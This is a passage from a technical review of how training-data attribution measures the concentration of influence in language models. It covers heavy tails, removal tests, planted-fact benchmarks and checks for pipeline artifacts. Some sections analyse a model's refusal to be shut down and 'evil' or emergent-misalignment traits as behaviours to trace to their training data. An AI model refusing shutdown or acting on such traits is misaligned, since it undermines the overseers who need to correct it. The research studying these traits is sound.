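Some of that concentration would appear in any distribution, because the top 1 percent of sequences always holds more than 1 percent of the positive influence unless all the scores are equal. If the scores follow a normal distribution centred on zero, for example, the sequences more than z standard deviations above zero hold a share of e^(−z²/2) of the positive influence. The top 1 percent of all sequences begins at z = 2.33, so it holds 6.7 percent.

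A Laplace distribution has somewhat heavier tails. It is an exponential distribution and its mirror image joined at zero, so the top fraction q of its positive scores holds q(1 + ln(1/q)) of the total positive score. Half of the sequences have positive scores, so the top 1 percent of all sequences is the top 2 percent of the positive ones. Their share is 0.02 × (1 + 3.91), or 9.8 percent.

The next table gives these baselines for several groups. It matters whether a percentage refers to all sequences or only to those with positive scores.

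| Group | Share of positive influence, normal | Share of positive influence, Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of all sequences | 6.7% | 9.8% |
| Top 1% of positive sequences | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| Top 5% of positive sequences | 15% | 20% |
| Top 10% of positive sequences | 26% | 33% |
| Top 10% of all sequences | 44% | 52% |

The low end of the reported range, 12 percent, is only slightly above the Laplace baseline. If fewer than half of the scores were positive, that share wouldn't require a heavier tail. For example, if 30 percent of the scores were positive and followed an exponential distribution, the top 1 percent of all sequences would hold 15 percent.

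At the high end, the top 1 percent of sequences hold 52 percent of the positive influence. If half of the scores are positive, the average sequence in that group has about 53 times as much influence as the average positive sequence outside it, compared with about 5 times under a Laplace distribution. Some queries therefore do have a group of unusually influential sequences. The scan used no word filter or L1 penalty, so neither can explain this result.

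The top 1 percent of 5 million sequences is still 50,000 sequences, or about 26 million tokens. If the same pattern held in a corpus of 200 million sequences, a developer would have to find 2 million of them to remove half of the positive influence on the most concentrated query.

### A second scan, with a thinner tail

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did a similar analysis of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They randomly sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each from the pretraining data. For each model, they computed every document's influence on the answers to 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. They divided each score by the answer's information content in nats to compare long and short answers. This doesn't affect the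 shares, because it divides every score for a query by the same number.

On a log-log plot of score against rank, the top 500 scores for each query lay close to a straight line. The average slope was about −0.36 for reasoning questions that the models answered correctly, and −0.32 to −0.34 for factual questions. At −0.36, a document's score falls by 22 percent each time its rank doubles, and the top 10 documents hold about 7 percent of the total for the 500. The corresponding slope for the shutdown query, under the density convention, is −0.78. Both analyses used the top 0.01 percent of about 5 million samples, so the tails that Ruis and colleagues found appear much thinner, although the models and fitting methods also differ.

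They found that the top 5 percent of positive documents held about 20 percent of the positive influence. An exponential distribution gives the same share, and the positive half of a normal distribution gives 15 percent, which is not much less. The share alone is therefore not evidence of a heavy tail.

The slope is such evidence. The top 500 of 5 million scores would have a slope of about −0.1 if the scores followed a Laplace distribution, and about −0.06 if they followed a normal distribution. The scores at the very top are therefore more unequal than thin tails would make them, even though the top 5 percent holds an ordinary share. Both findings can be true because the top 5 percent contains roughly 125,000 documents, so the 500 at the very top can have unusual scores and still make little difference to the share.

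The steepest slope, −0.45, may be an error. It came from a question about the line through (41, 23) and (18, 92). The top document, a table of times for a 1946 lunar eclipse over an island in Kiribati, had no apparent connection to the question. Ruis and colleagues suggest that noise may explain this. Errors tend to inflate the scores at the top of any ranking, because a document is more likely to come first if its error is positive. This was the only query with an unrelated document in first place, but they noticed irrelevant documents more often in the larger model's rankings than in the smaller model's.

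The top documents can also hold a larger share of the influence while contributing less. For the 35-billion-parameter model, they held a larger share of the positive influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones, but their influence per nat was usually lower. Suppose the top documents contribute 2 of 10 units of influence for a factual question and 0.5 of 2 units for a reasoning question. Their share is higher for the reasoning question, at 25 percent rather than 20, but their contribution is a quarter as large. Ruis and colleagues had expected influence to be more concentrated for factual questions, and suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times before memorising it.

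### What a random sample can miss

Ruis and colleagues point out that their sample may have missed rare but highly influential documents. If it did, the models might depend on a few specific documents for reasoning, which is the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

Random sampling keeps strong and weak documents at the same rate, but it can badly understate concentration when the important documents are very rare. Suppose a corpus contains 2 billion documents and ten of them hold half of all the influence on an answer. A random sample of 5 million includes each document with a probability of 1 in 400, so it misses all ten 97.5 percent of the time. Nearly every sample would therefore show diffuse influence, and the occasional exception would show one document with far more influence than all the others combined. Averaged over many samples, the ten documents' share would be about 2.4 percent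 instead of 50.

Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for their reasoning questions. The top documents were clearly relevant, and many demonstrated the right kind of calculation. The sample also included documents with answers to many of the individual reasoning steps, but these didn't rank highly. It would also be strange if a model had to rely on very rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers, since such calculations are common in ordinary text. These arguments are convincing for arithmetic, but they would be weaker for an obscure fact that appears in only a few documents.

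### The lower ranks and the negative scores

A top-k report leaves out the great majority of documents, whose individual influence is small. This omission may matter because their scores don't appear to be only noise. Ruis and colleagues compared the scores of all 5 million documents across pairs of questions and found strong correlations when both questions required the same calculation. For one pair of questions about slopes, the correlation was 0.89. Most pairs of factual questions had no correlation.

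This suggests that many documents helped with the general method and not just with one question. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the highest scores disproportionately affect a correlation and because some of the similarity came from the layout of the answers. Still, a reader who saw only ten documents for each question couldn't discover this pattern.

The reported shares also leave out the negative scores, which belong to documents that make the answer less likely. Grosse and colleagues call their measure "very crude" for this reason. If many sequences raise or lower the answer's likelihood at random, most of their effects cancel out, so adding up only the positive scores makes the total too large. Because the shares are fractions of this total, they suspect that the shares understate the concentration, and they know of no good way to correct this.

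Suppose 1,000 of a million sequences have an influence of 0.01 each, for a total of 10. The scores of the other 999,000 vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.0001. Their positive scores add up to about 40, so the strong sequences hold only 20 percent of the positive influence. But the positive and negative scores of the weak sequences nearly cancel, leaving a net effect of about 0.1, positive or negative, so the strong sequences are responsible for almost all of the net effect.

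Dividing by the net effect instead gives a percentage that becomes less meaningful as the net effect approaches zero. If the positive scores add up to 10 and the negative ones to −9, a group of documents with a total score of 3 holds 30 percent of the positive influence and 300 percent of the net influence.

Negative scores can also reflect real influence. An essay arguing that machines should accept being switched off might make the refusal less likely, so deleting the essay would make it more likely. Ruis and colleagues also doubt whether it makes sense to divide by the positive influence alone. They plotted the negative scores separately and found a distribution similar to that of the positive scores. Code was strongly overrepresented among both the most positive and the most negative documents for reasoning questions, which would be surprising if the negative scores were pure noise.

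### Heavy tails and small effects

Grosse and colleagues concluded that many training sequences contributed to each answer. Heavy tails don't contradict this, because they based the conclusion on the absolute size of the scores.

For the model with 52 billion parameters, scores above 0.1 nats were rare, and none of the eight plotted queries had a sequence above 1 nat. Adding another copy of a sequence with a score of 0.1 nats would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 1.11. So a sequence with a thousand times the typical influence can still have a small effect on the answer.

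Suppose the top sequence for the shutdown query scores 0.1 and scores fall with rank r as r^(−0.78). The top 10 add up to 0.36 nats and the top 500 to about 1.4 nats, enough to multiply the probability of the refusal by four. But the refusal is 58 words long. If the model gives each word a probability of one third, the refusal's information content is about 64 nats.

The scores are similarly small for a physics question about where a bullet would go if there were no gravity or air resistance. Grosse and colleagues list six of the most influential sequences for the largest model, with scores from 0.061 down to 0.045. The six scores add up to 0.30 nats, so another copy of each sequence would raise the probability of the answer by about 35 percent. One of the six is about how photographers use light, and the only connection a reviewer could find was the word "shots".

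Comparing the scores with the information content has a weakness, though, because much of the information in a long answer concerns ordinary grammar and word choice, which a model learns from nearly all of its training text. Whether the assistant refuses or agrees may depend on a difference of only 2 or 3 nats, and a few dozen sequences with scores near 0.1 could supply that. The comparison is also less persuasive for short answers. An answer like "hydrogen and oxygen" may be so predictable to a good model that it contains only about 1 nat or less.

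The heavy tail is another reason for caution, because Grosse and colleagues scanned only part of the corpus. Under the power law for the shutdown query, the highest score grows roughly in proportion to the number of sequences raised to the power 0.78, whereas with a thin tail it would rise only slightly in a larger scan. A corpus 40 times as large as the scan would have a top score about 18 times as high, so a maximum of 0.1 nats in the scan would suggest one of about 1.8 nats in the corpus. This assumes that the power law continues well beyond the scores used to fit it, which nobody has checked.

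*Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) provides a significance test for whether a maximum influence is unusually high. Some example always ranks first, so the test compares the highest influence with the distribution of maximums that random variation in the data would produce. The paper derives this distribution for ordinary linear regression. For sets of a fixed size, the distribution has a heavy tail if the data do, so even a very high maximum may not be unusual. Applying the test to language models would require extending it well beyond linear regression.

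### Sequences that researchers pass over

A printed list may also leave out some of the highest-scoring sequences. Grosse and colleagues noticed that sequences often seemed irrelevant when nearly all of their influence came from a few tokens. To detect them, they take the influence of each token and compute

√(sum of squared influences) / (sum of absolute influences).

This ratio is 1 if a single token has all the influence, 0.71 if two tokens share it equally and 0.58 if three do. The paper marks a sequence as spurious when the ratio is above 2/3, which mostly means that one or two tokens dominate. Unless otherwise noted, its examples are the highest-ranked sequences not marked as spurious.

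They don't know whether the excluded sequences are errors or real influences. They describe the exclusion rule as a way of choosing examples to show, so the power laws and the shares presumably still include these sequences. If many of them are errors, part of the heavy tail could be an error too, and readers couldn't tell this from the examples shown, which look relevant.

Ruis and colleagues also used a different ranking when they examined the documents' content. To reduce noise, they first divided each score by the size of the document's training gradient. This is a sensible way to find relevant text, but it means the documents they describe don't necessarily account for the slopes and shares they report.

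Yu and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the passage that teaches a fact may be only a small part of a document, and that adding up the scores of all the tokens dilutes that passage's contribution. They therefore score each document using only its k highest token scores, which improved recall in fact tracing by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods and datasets.

For facts, influence from a few tokens can be the best sign of a real source. But a score based only on a document's highest-scoring tokens is unsuitable for measuring shares of total influence. The highest few of several hundred token scores will nearly always be positive, even in an irrelevant document. Almost no document would then have a negative score, and the total would no longer represent the combined effect of the corpus.

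### What recent studies report

Most studies from 2026 still report only part of the distribution, often because they have a different purpose. Sindlinger and colleagues measure the fraction of the top k examples that have a relevant property. This tests whether a method finds suitable text, but it doesn't show how much influence the examples below rank k have.

The tail-patch test has the same limit. Li and colleagues note in *LoRIF* that it uses only the top k examples, while the linear datamodeling score adds up every example's score. They found that methods that did better on one measure generally did better on the other, except for the method based on similarity between internal representations. The tail-patch test, which takes less compute, is therefore useful for comparing methods on large models, but two models could get the same result with very different amounts of influence outside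 the top k.

*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares the top and bottom 5 percent of examples sampled from the training data of models with up to 12 billion parameters. The comparison includes the negative end of the ranking, which a list of top documents omits, but leaves out the 90 percent in between.

*Small edits, large models* (2026), a study of how advocacy on Wikipedia affects the values of language models, reports which kinds of documents appear in the top k and whether average scores differ between groups. The averages use scores from the whole ranking, so they can reveal an effect spread over many documents. The researchers repeated the analysis with five random training orders because earlier work had suggested that scores from a single order could contain noise that their usual checks missed. They trust a document's rank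 only if it recurs in a substantial fraction of the runs. The same precaution would also help with results like the eclipse table.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) comes closest to reporting everything. Chen, Luo and Pan studied induction heads, components of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and "A" appears again, the head makes "B" more likely. In models with 14 to 160 million parameters, they scored every training sample from the period when these heads formed, 0.8 to 1.2 million per model. They didn't use a random subset because it could miss rare but important examples.

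The top 10 percent of samples held up to 50 percent of the influence. A Laplace distribution, which has thin tails, would give 33 percent if this means the top tenth of positive samples and 52 percent if it means the top tenth of all samples. Chen and colleagues restrict this part of their analysis to positive scores, so 33 percent is probably the right baseline. If so, the influence is more concentrated than thin tails would produce.

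They also plot the full distribution, including the negative scores, for all four models. It follows a power law with an exponent close to 3, and the positive scores sum to substantially more than the negative ones. So the negative scores don't cancel most of the positive influence here, but a share of the positive total is still different from a share of the net effect.

Despite the heavy tail, induction heads still developed when Chen and colleagues randomly excluded 95 percent of the training samples in the period. The high-scoring samples were also spread evenly through the period instead of clustering around the moment the heads appeared. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads result from gradual accumulation across the training data, and that the most influential samples mainly affect how quickly the heads form.

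## What do removal tests and planted sources show?

In a removal test, researchers retrain a model without chosen examples and measure how its output changes. If deleting 40 images reliably changes a prediction, the prediction depended on those images, however the researchers chose them. A word filter or an L1 penalty may lead them to test the wrong examples, but it doesn't change the effect of removing the ones they test.

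A removal test is harder to interpret when deleting the top-ranked examples barely changes the model's behaviour. The behaviour may depend on a great many examples, or the ranking may have missed the few that matter. Planted sources help distinguish these cases. Researchers invent a fact, write training documents that teach it, and count how many of those documents an attribution method finds.

### How few images can change a prediction

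Ilyas and colleagues define the data support of a test image as the smallest set of training images whose removal makes classifiers misclassify that image on average. They could not test every subset of the 50,000 training images, so they used their fitted datamodels to guide the search. For each of 300 random CIFAR-10 test images, they removed the 10 training images with the largest weights, then the top 20, the top 40 and so on. After each removal, they retrained a few classifiers and measured the average margin, which is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label. They estimated how many images they would have to remove for the margin to reach zero and added 20 percent to be safe.

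Ilyas and colleagues estimated that for about half of the test images, removing 250 or fewer training images would make the classifiers get the image wrong. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as fewer than 200.) For 20 percent of them, the estimate was fewer than 40. They then retrained without each estimated set, and the classifiers got over 90 percent of the 300 test images wrong. In those cases, the estimate is a confirmed upper bound, and an even smaller set might have worked.

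This is strong evidence that many image predictions have a small necessary set, meaning a group of training images without which the prediction fails. The datamodel's penalty can't have produced this result, because if it had led the search to poor candidates, the estimated sets would have been too large.

### Why a small necessary set can hold little of the influence

The experiment doesn't show that the remaining images contribute nothing. If the effects of removing images simply add up, a prediction flips once the combined weight of the removed images exceeds the margin. Those images then hold this share of all the influence in favour of the prediction:

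share ≈ margin / total weight of all supporting images.

Suppose 5,000 training images support a prediction, each with a weight of 0.002, for a total of 10, and the other 45,000 images count against it. The support is spread evenly, but the number of images that must be removed to change the predicted class depends on how close the prediction is to the decision boundary.

| Margin | Images to remove | Share of supporting influence they hold |
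|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51 | 1% |
| 0.4 | 201 | 4% |
| 2.0 | 1,001 | 20% |

In the second row, removing 0.4 percent of the training set changes the answer, even though 96 percent of the support comes from the images that remain. We therefore can't tell from data support sizes how concentrated influence is unless we also know the margins and the total support.

Comparing the result with random removal doesn't show that the 250 chosen images are exceptional either, because random removal takes out supporting and opposing images at the same rate. Classifiers trained on a random half of CIFAR-10 are still 90 percent accurate. If the opposing images in the second row have a total weight of −9.6, removing a random half of the training images lowers the margin from 0.4 to about 0.2, and the classifier still gets the image right.

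A better comparison is with other methods of finding images that support a prediction. Ilyas and colleagues tried influence functions, a simpler gradient method called TracIn, and closeness in the internal representations of a pretrained network. The best of these needed more than 600 images to flip 20 percent of the predictions, while datamodels needed fewer than 40. If every supporting image had the same weight, any method that picked only supporting images would need the same number. The gap, which is at least 15-fold, suggests that some images have much more influence than others, although part of it may arise because the other methods picked some images that didn't support the prediction.

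They also checked whether datamodels predict the effect of removing groups of 10 to 1,280 images, and found a rank correlation of 0.98 between predicted and actual effects. Each group consisted of the images with the highest or lowest weights, or those ranked highest by one of the three alternative methods. No group was a large set of zero-weight images, so the test doesn't show how much those images contribute together.

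### Removal tests on fine-tuned language models

Language models may behave differently from small image classifiers. Ruis and colleagues ran removal tests to check the influence functions they used in their study of reasoning. They fine-tuned a language model, scored each fine-tuning example by its influence on 50 validation examples, and removed the highest-scoring ones. They then fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining examples, five times for each condition, and compared the results with those from removing examples at random or by TracIn score.

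The table shows the largest removal in each of their three tests. WikiText-2 is a set of Wikipedia articles, scored by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. DROP and RACE test reading comprehension and are scored by accuracy.

| Dataset | Model | Examples removed | Random removal | TracIn | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 300 of 4,656 | 22.15 | 22.45 | 23.05 |
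| DROP | 7 billion parameters | 2,000 of 8,000 | 57% | 43% | 38% |
| RACE | 7 billion parameters | 2,500 of 10,000 | 81% | 79% | 74% |

Removing influential examples hurt performance more than random removal in every test, so the scores contain information about cause and effect. The smaller removals give a rough idea of how unequal the examples' effects were. On WikiText-2, removing the top 50 raised perplexity by 0.40 compared with random removal, and removing the next 250 added another 0.50. On average, each of the top 50 therefore had about four times the effect of each of the next 250. On DROP, removing the top 500 lowered accuracy by 10 points and removing the next 1,500 lowered it by 9 more, so each of the top 500 had about three times the effect of each of the next 1,500.

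These differences are moderate and don't suggest that a handful of examples accounted for most of the effect. But the scores measured influence on 50 questions together, so an example that strongly affected only one question would not stand out. Ruis and colleagues also warn that their scores estimate the effect of removing single examples and may not capture the effects of removing many at once. They did not run the test on pretraining data because of the cost, so it supports their method but not the specific shares they report for pretraining.

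### Facts with known sources

The made-up functions that Yu and colleagues taught a language model are part of a benchmark called CATT (Controlled Attribution Benchmark). Yu and colleagues could choose how many documents supported each fact, so CATT directly tests how well attribution methods work when that support is spread across many documents.

They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on 50 facts, each stated in 1 to 50 differently worded documents. For a fact with N documents, they took the N highest-ranked documents and calculated what fraction of the true sources were among them. EK-FAC in the table is the version of influence functions that Grosse and colleagues used.

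| Documents per fact | Passes over each document | TRAK | EK-FAC | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 7 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

When each fact had 50 source documents, TRAK's top 50 contained three or four of them on average. A reader who checked that list for relevant documents might conclude that the fact came from three or four documents, when it came from 50. BM25 found every source because the functions had rare names.

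The decline in the table may come from the number of documents or from how often the model saw each one. Yu and colleagues kept the total amount of training roughly constant, so the model saw each document 200 times when there was one per fact and 4 times when there were 50. A document seen only 4 times may affect the model less. Dividing a fixed amount of training among more documents is, in one sense, what spreading support means, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

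TRAK's compression accounts for part of its decline. When Yu and colleagues compressed the gradients to about 127,000 numbers instead of 4,000, TRAK's recall with 50 documents was 0.51. Most other gradient-based methods had low recall whatever the number of documents, so their recall could not fall much.

Some decline is also expected from any method that scores documents one at a time, for the same reason that duplicated passages score near zero. When 50 documents support the same fact, even perfectly accurate scores would be close to zero, and small errors would scramble the ranking. The safest conclusion is that TRAK and EK-FAC, as researchers normally use them, recover spread-out support less well than support from a single document, so their lists are weak evidence against diffuse influence.

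### Testing a sparse score against the truth

Yu and colleagues greatly improved recall with two changes to the scores. The usual loss for a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives it. They replaced this with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in size:

gradient of usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds.

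If the model has learned a document so well that it predicts the answer token with a probability of 0.99, the gradient of the usual loss is only a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. That token then contributes almost nothing to the document's score, even though the model learns the fact from it. Using log-odds as the loss restores the token's contribution.

The other change was to average only the ten highest token scores in each document. This assumes sparsity, because it treats the rest of the document as irrelevant. One test used 50 documents per fact and distractors that copied the question's format. In that test, a method that compares gradients directly had a recall of 0.01 with the original scores, 0.30 with only the top-ten averaging, 0.35 with only the new loss, and 1.00 with both. The gains of 35 to 72 percentage points across methods also came from both changes together.

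Yu and colleagues knew the true sources, unlike researchers who fit a datamodel to an ordinary prediction, so they could see that the sparsity assumption helped. But they confirmed only that a few tokens matter within each document. Each fact still had 50 source documents, and the sparse score was better at finding all of them.

Sparsity also explains only part of the improvement. The distractors were about 12 tokens long and the real sources about 240, so averaging over tokens favoured the distractors. When Yu and colleagues summed the tokens' log-odds scores instead of averaging them, the same method's mean recall across different numbers of documents per fact rose from 0.05 to 0.85. Without distractors, the new loss alone brought recall to 0.99.

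They then tried the changes on FTRACE-TREX, an existing dataset of real facts annotated with the training examples that state each one. They fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter model on 1.56 million examples and chose 50 facts it had learned during this training. In total, 11,522 examples stated one of these facts. They removed the same number of examples by several methods and retrained the model up to eight times for each. Models retrained with nothing removed answered 86 percent of the 50 questions correctly.

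| Examples removed | Fraction of fact-stating examples removed | Fall in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All that state one of the facts | 100% | 9 |
| Top BM25 results | 76% | 15 |
| Top EK-FAC results, usual loss | 17% | 30 |
| Top EK-FAC results, negative log-odds | 27% | 44 |

Removing every example marked as stating the facts lowered accuracy surprisingly little. Removing the examples EK-FAC identified lowered it much more, even though most of the marked examples stayed in the training data. Some of the examples EK-FAC identified taught the general pattern of a relation, such as how to answer questions about birthplaces, and accuracy on other facts with the same relations also fell by 15 points. Keeping only the top ten tokens made little difference on this dataset, changing the fall in accuracy by at most six points.

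The removed examples made up 0.7 percent of the training data, or about 230 per fact, and removing them made about half of the correct answers wrong. So language models can also have small necessary sets, at least for facts learned in fine-tuning. Those sets can be very different from a list of documents that state the fact.

### Removal tests for behavioural traits

Refusing to be shut down is more like a trait, such as a tendency to give harmful advice, than like knowing a fact. Paulo and colleagues ran some of the most careful removal tests on such a trait in their study of emergent misalignment, retraining the model 12 times for each condition. Removing the most influential fifth of the bad career advice from the training data lowered the misalignment rate from about 45 to 40 percent. Removing a random fifth barely changed the rate, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to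 almost 55 percent. The examples therefore differ in their effects, but the model gave misaligned answers less than 5 percent of the time before this training, so removing the most influential fifth reversed only about an eighth of the increase.

They also trained models on small parts of the data. Just 5 percent of the examples, about 300, produced as much misalignment as all 5,900, and a random 5 percent worked too. A small sufficient set is evidence of concentrated influence only if random sets of the same size are not sufficient, so this result doesn't show concentration. If we divided the data at random into 20 parts, we would expect almost any one of them to be sufficient, and no single part would be necessary because the other 19 would remain.

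Training on 5 percent of the data produced misalignment rates from about 20 to 60 percent, depending on which examples were selected. But the influential examples differed between models. For career and educational advice, two models' influence scores were sometimes negatively correlated, whereas scores from repeated runs of one model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. A developer therefore couldn't assume that a list of the most harmful examples for one model would apply to another.

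In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) reach the stronger conclusion that a small fraction of the data can dominate misalignment. They fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on datasets that were half harmless and half harmful, and measured traits such as "evil" on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the traits. Training on only the top 10 to 20 percent could make a model much more "evil" than training on everything. For a dataset of insecure code, the "evil" score was about 1 after training on everything and about 10 after training on only the top examples.

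The mixed datasets make this conclusion doubtful. A method that only separates harmful from harmless examples would fill the top 20 percent with harmful ones, so the model would train on almost entirely harmful data instead of an even mixture. That alone could raise the score, even if every harmful example had the same influence. A fairer test would compare the top 20 percent with a random sample of the harmful half.

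Another test used an ordinary dataset of human-written conversations. Fine-tuning on all of it raised the "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3, while fine-tuning on only the 5 percent ranked safest gave a score of 0.8 with the same ability to follow instructions. This result is useful for developers, but because it involved discarding 95 percent of the data, it doesn't show that the harm came from a few conversations. Some of the improvement may also have come from training on less data.

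### Why rewriting examples has larger effects than deleting them

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared deleting training examples with rewriting the responses in them. They mainly studied abstention, a model's tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. For four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they selected the 2.5 percent of fine-tuning examples with the highest or lowest influence scores. Deleting these examples, or doubling their weight, had weak effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. Replacing their responses with ones that declined to answer, or with ones that answered anyway, had large and consistent effects.

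They found a similar pattern in how a model with 7 billion parameters refused harmful requests. The table shows what happened when they deleted the examples that supposedly supported refusal most, or rewrote them to discourage refusal. Higher scores mean safer behaviour.

| Intervention on 2.5% of the data | HarmBench score | WildGuard score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.937 |
| Delete influential examples | 0.825 | 0.947 |
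| Delete random examples | 0.806 | 0.921 |
| Rewrite influential examples | 0.416 | 0.514 |
| Rewrite random examples | 0.631 | 0.677 |

Deleting influential examples had no more effect than deleting random ones. Rewriting the influential examples had a much larger effect, but rewriting random examples had about half that effect on HarmBench and over 60 percent of it on WildGuard. On a third test, which used harmful jailbreak prompts, rewriting random examples worked almost as well as rewriting influential ones.

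*Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) reports a similar result for emergent misalignment. At a dose of 25 percent, correcting selected harmful examples reduced misalignment more than deleting them.

Rewriting training examples is a poor measure of how much the originals contributed. Deleting an example only removes its contribution, while rewriting it also adds a new one in the opposite direction. If an example originally added 0.01 to an output and its rewritten version subtracts 0.50, rewriting changes the output by 0.51, but only 0.01 of that comes from the original example. With image classifiers, Ilyas and colleagues could flip half of the CIFAR-10 test predictions by mislabelling 35 training images per prediction, far fewer than they had to remove to get the same result.

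Removing 2.5 percent of the data should have little effect if influence is diffuse and thousands of other examples also support refusal. Inaccurate influence scores could also explain the weak effect. Luo and colleagues' rewriting results are some evidence against inaccurate scores, since the scores did identify examples where rewriting had more effect. But rewriting an example can be an effective way to teach a new behaviour even if the original example didn't teach the old one.

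### A removal test on pretraining data

Tests on pretraining are rarer. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes one by Coalson and colleagues, who trained a 160-million-parameter model on one billion tokens of web text and traced its toxic language with influence functions. Dropping the highest-scoring 10 percent of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Dropping half of all documents reduced it by 33 percent but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

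Matlin and colleagues attribute this result to the document scores, which mixed up toxic passages with shared function words and with isolated unusual tokens in harmless text. Without that explanation, the result would suggest that toxicity came from a very large number of documents. Coalson and colleagues selected about 2 percent of the tokens, chosen for dense clusters of high scores, and penalised the model for learning them. Toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. But the penalty, like rewriting, adds a signal against the behaviour, which simply leaving the tokens out would not do, so the large effect doesn't show that those tokens had caused most of the toxicity.

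## How can a study check whether its own pipeline made the concentration?

Researchers can change one design choice at a time and see whether the concentration remains. Most of the checks below reuse models or gradients the study already has, so they need little extra computation.

| Design choice | Check | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilter | Score a random sample of rejected documents and scale it up | Standard in survey statistics, applied to attribution here |
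| Prefilter | Widen the filter and plot the share | Worked out here |
| L1 penalty | Compare prediction errors with ridge and mixed penalties | Standard in statistics, applied to datamodels here |
| L1 penalty | Let the data choose between sparse and dense weights | Published in economics, adapted here |
| Top-k report | Remove the top k for many values of k, with random removal as a control | Published attribution studies |
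| Top-k report | State the number scored, the estimated total and the negative part | Worked out here |
| Whole pipeline | Run it on data where influence is known to be diffuse | Partly published |

### Sampling the rejected documents

Suppose a filter rejects R documents and the researchers score a random n of them. Then

estimated total = Σ (candidates' scores) + (R/n) × Σ (sampled rejects' scores).

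In the million-document example, the filter keeps 10,000 documents with a total influence of 1.099, and the 100 strong documents appear to hold 91 percent of it. A random sample of 10,000 from the 990,000 rejected documents has a total influence of 0.1. Each sampled document represents 99 rejected ones, so the estimated influence of all the rejected documents is 9.9. Adding this to the 1.099 gives a total of 10.999, and the strong documents' share falls to the correct 9.1 percent.

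One random sample from the whole corpus can serve every query, as long as the researchers leave out each query's existing candidates when they use the sample for that query. With 100 queries and 10,000 candidates each, the filter requires up to a million gradients, and the shared sample adds only 10,000. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) points out that EK-FAC needs a lot of computation up front to approximate the Hessian, but a study that has scored its candidates has already done that computation.

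Sindlinger and colleagues used a similar design in their experiments on facts. For each fact, they scored the same 5 million random sentences, plus an added set of all the training sentences that contained the fact. They were testing whether influential sentences had the right properties, so they didn't need to estimate a total. Calculating shares from such data would require giving each random sentence more weight than each added one.

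The main weakness of sampling is that it can miss rare documents with a large influence. If ten of the 990,000 rejects are such documents, a sample of 10,000 has only about a 10 percent chance of including any of them. Suppose each has an influence of 1.00, which brings the true total to 21. Nine times out of ten, the sample will miss them all and the estimate will be about 11. If it includes one or more, the estimate will be at least 110, because each sampled document counts 99 times. Even if the sample contains no such documents, the rejects could still include up to about 300 of them (at 95 percent confidence).

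Sampling more heavily just below the filter's cut-off helps if the missed documents are there. Suppose the researchers sample 5,000 documents from the next 90,000 in the word-search ranking and 5,000 from the remaining 900,000, and scale up the results for each group separately. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the ten strong documents rises to 44 percent if all ten are in the nearer group, but falls to 5 percent if they are all in the farther one.

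Errors in the scores are another problem. The weak documents in the example have an influence of 0.00001 each. If random errors give their scores a standard deviation of 0.0001, the estimate for the rejects is accurate to about 10 percent. With a standard deviation of 0.001, the error is as large as the estimate. The researchers also need to include negative scores in the sum. With the smaller errors, adding up only the positive scores would make the rejects' influence look 4.5 times as large as it is.

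A study can also test the text its filters rejected by removing some of it, which avoids relying on the sum of the scores. Sindlinger and colleagues describe such a test by Dai and colleagues (2026), who used filters to find sentences containing 15 grammatical patterns. Removing the most influential sentences that the filters had not matched lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. This shows that text outside the filters had an effect, but it doesn't measure that text's share of the total.

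### Widening the filter

Researchers can also plot how the top documents' share changes as the candidate set grows. They only need to score the widest set, because it contains all the narrower ones. In the million-document example, the strong documents' share falls from 91 percent with 10,000 candidates to 83 percent with 20,000 and 71 percent with 40,000. If the share is still falling at the widest setting, the result isn't ready to publish.

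The trend also gives a rough estimate of the total. Each additional 10,000 candidates adds 0.1, so the remaining 960,000 documents would add 9.6 at the same rate, for a total of 11. This estimate is probably too high for a real corpus, where documents further down the ranking are likely to have less influence. But the curve can also level off too early if many influential documents share no words with the query, because the filter reaches those last. Testing a random sample of the rejected documents can reveal this problem.

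The number of candidates can also affect whether a method finds the right documents. Chang and colleagues repeated an earlier test in which TRAK had to find sentences stating a fact among 300 distractors. TRAK's mean reciprocal rank was 0.401, but it fell to 0.001 when they used all 19.6 million sentences as candidates. They attribute most of the drop to how their version of TRAK scales its gradients. A method that works on a small candidate set therefore needs to be tested again on a large one.

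### Comparing penalties

Training the models is the expensive part of a datamodel, so fitting several regressions to the same models costs little. Besides L1 and ridge, researchers can try a mixed penalty called the elastic net,

λ [α Σ|wⱼ| + (1 − α) Σ wⱼ²],

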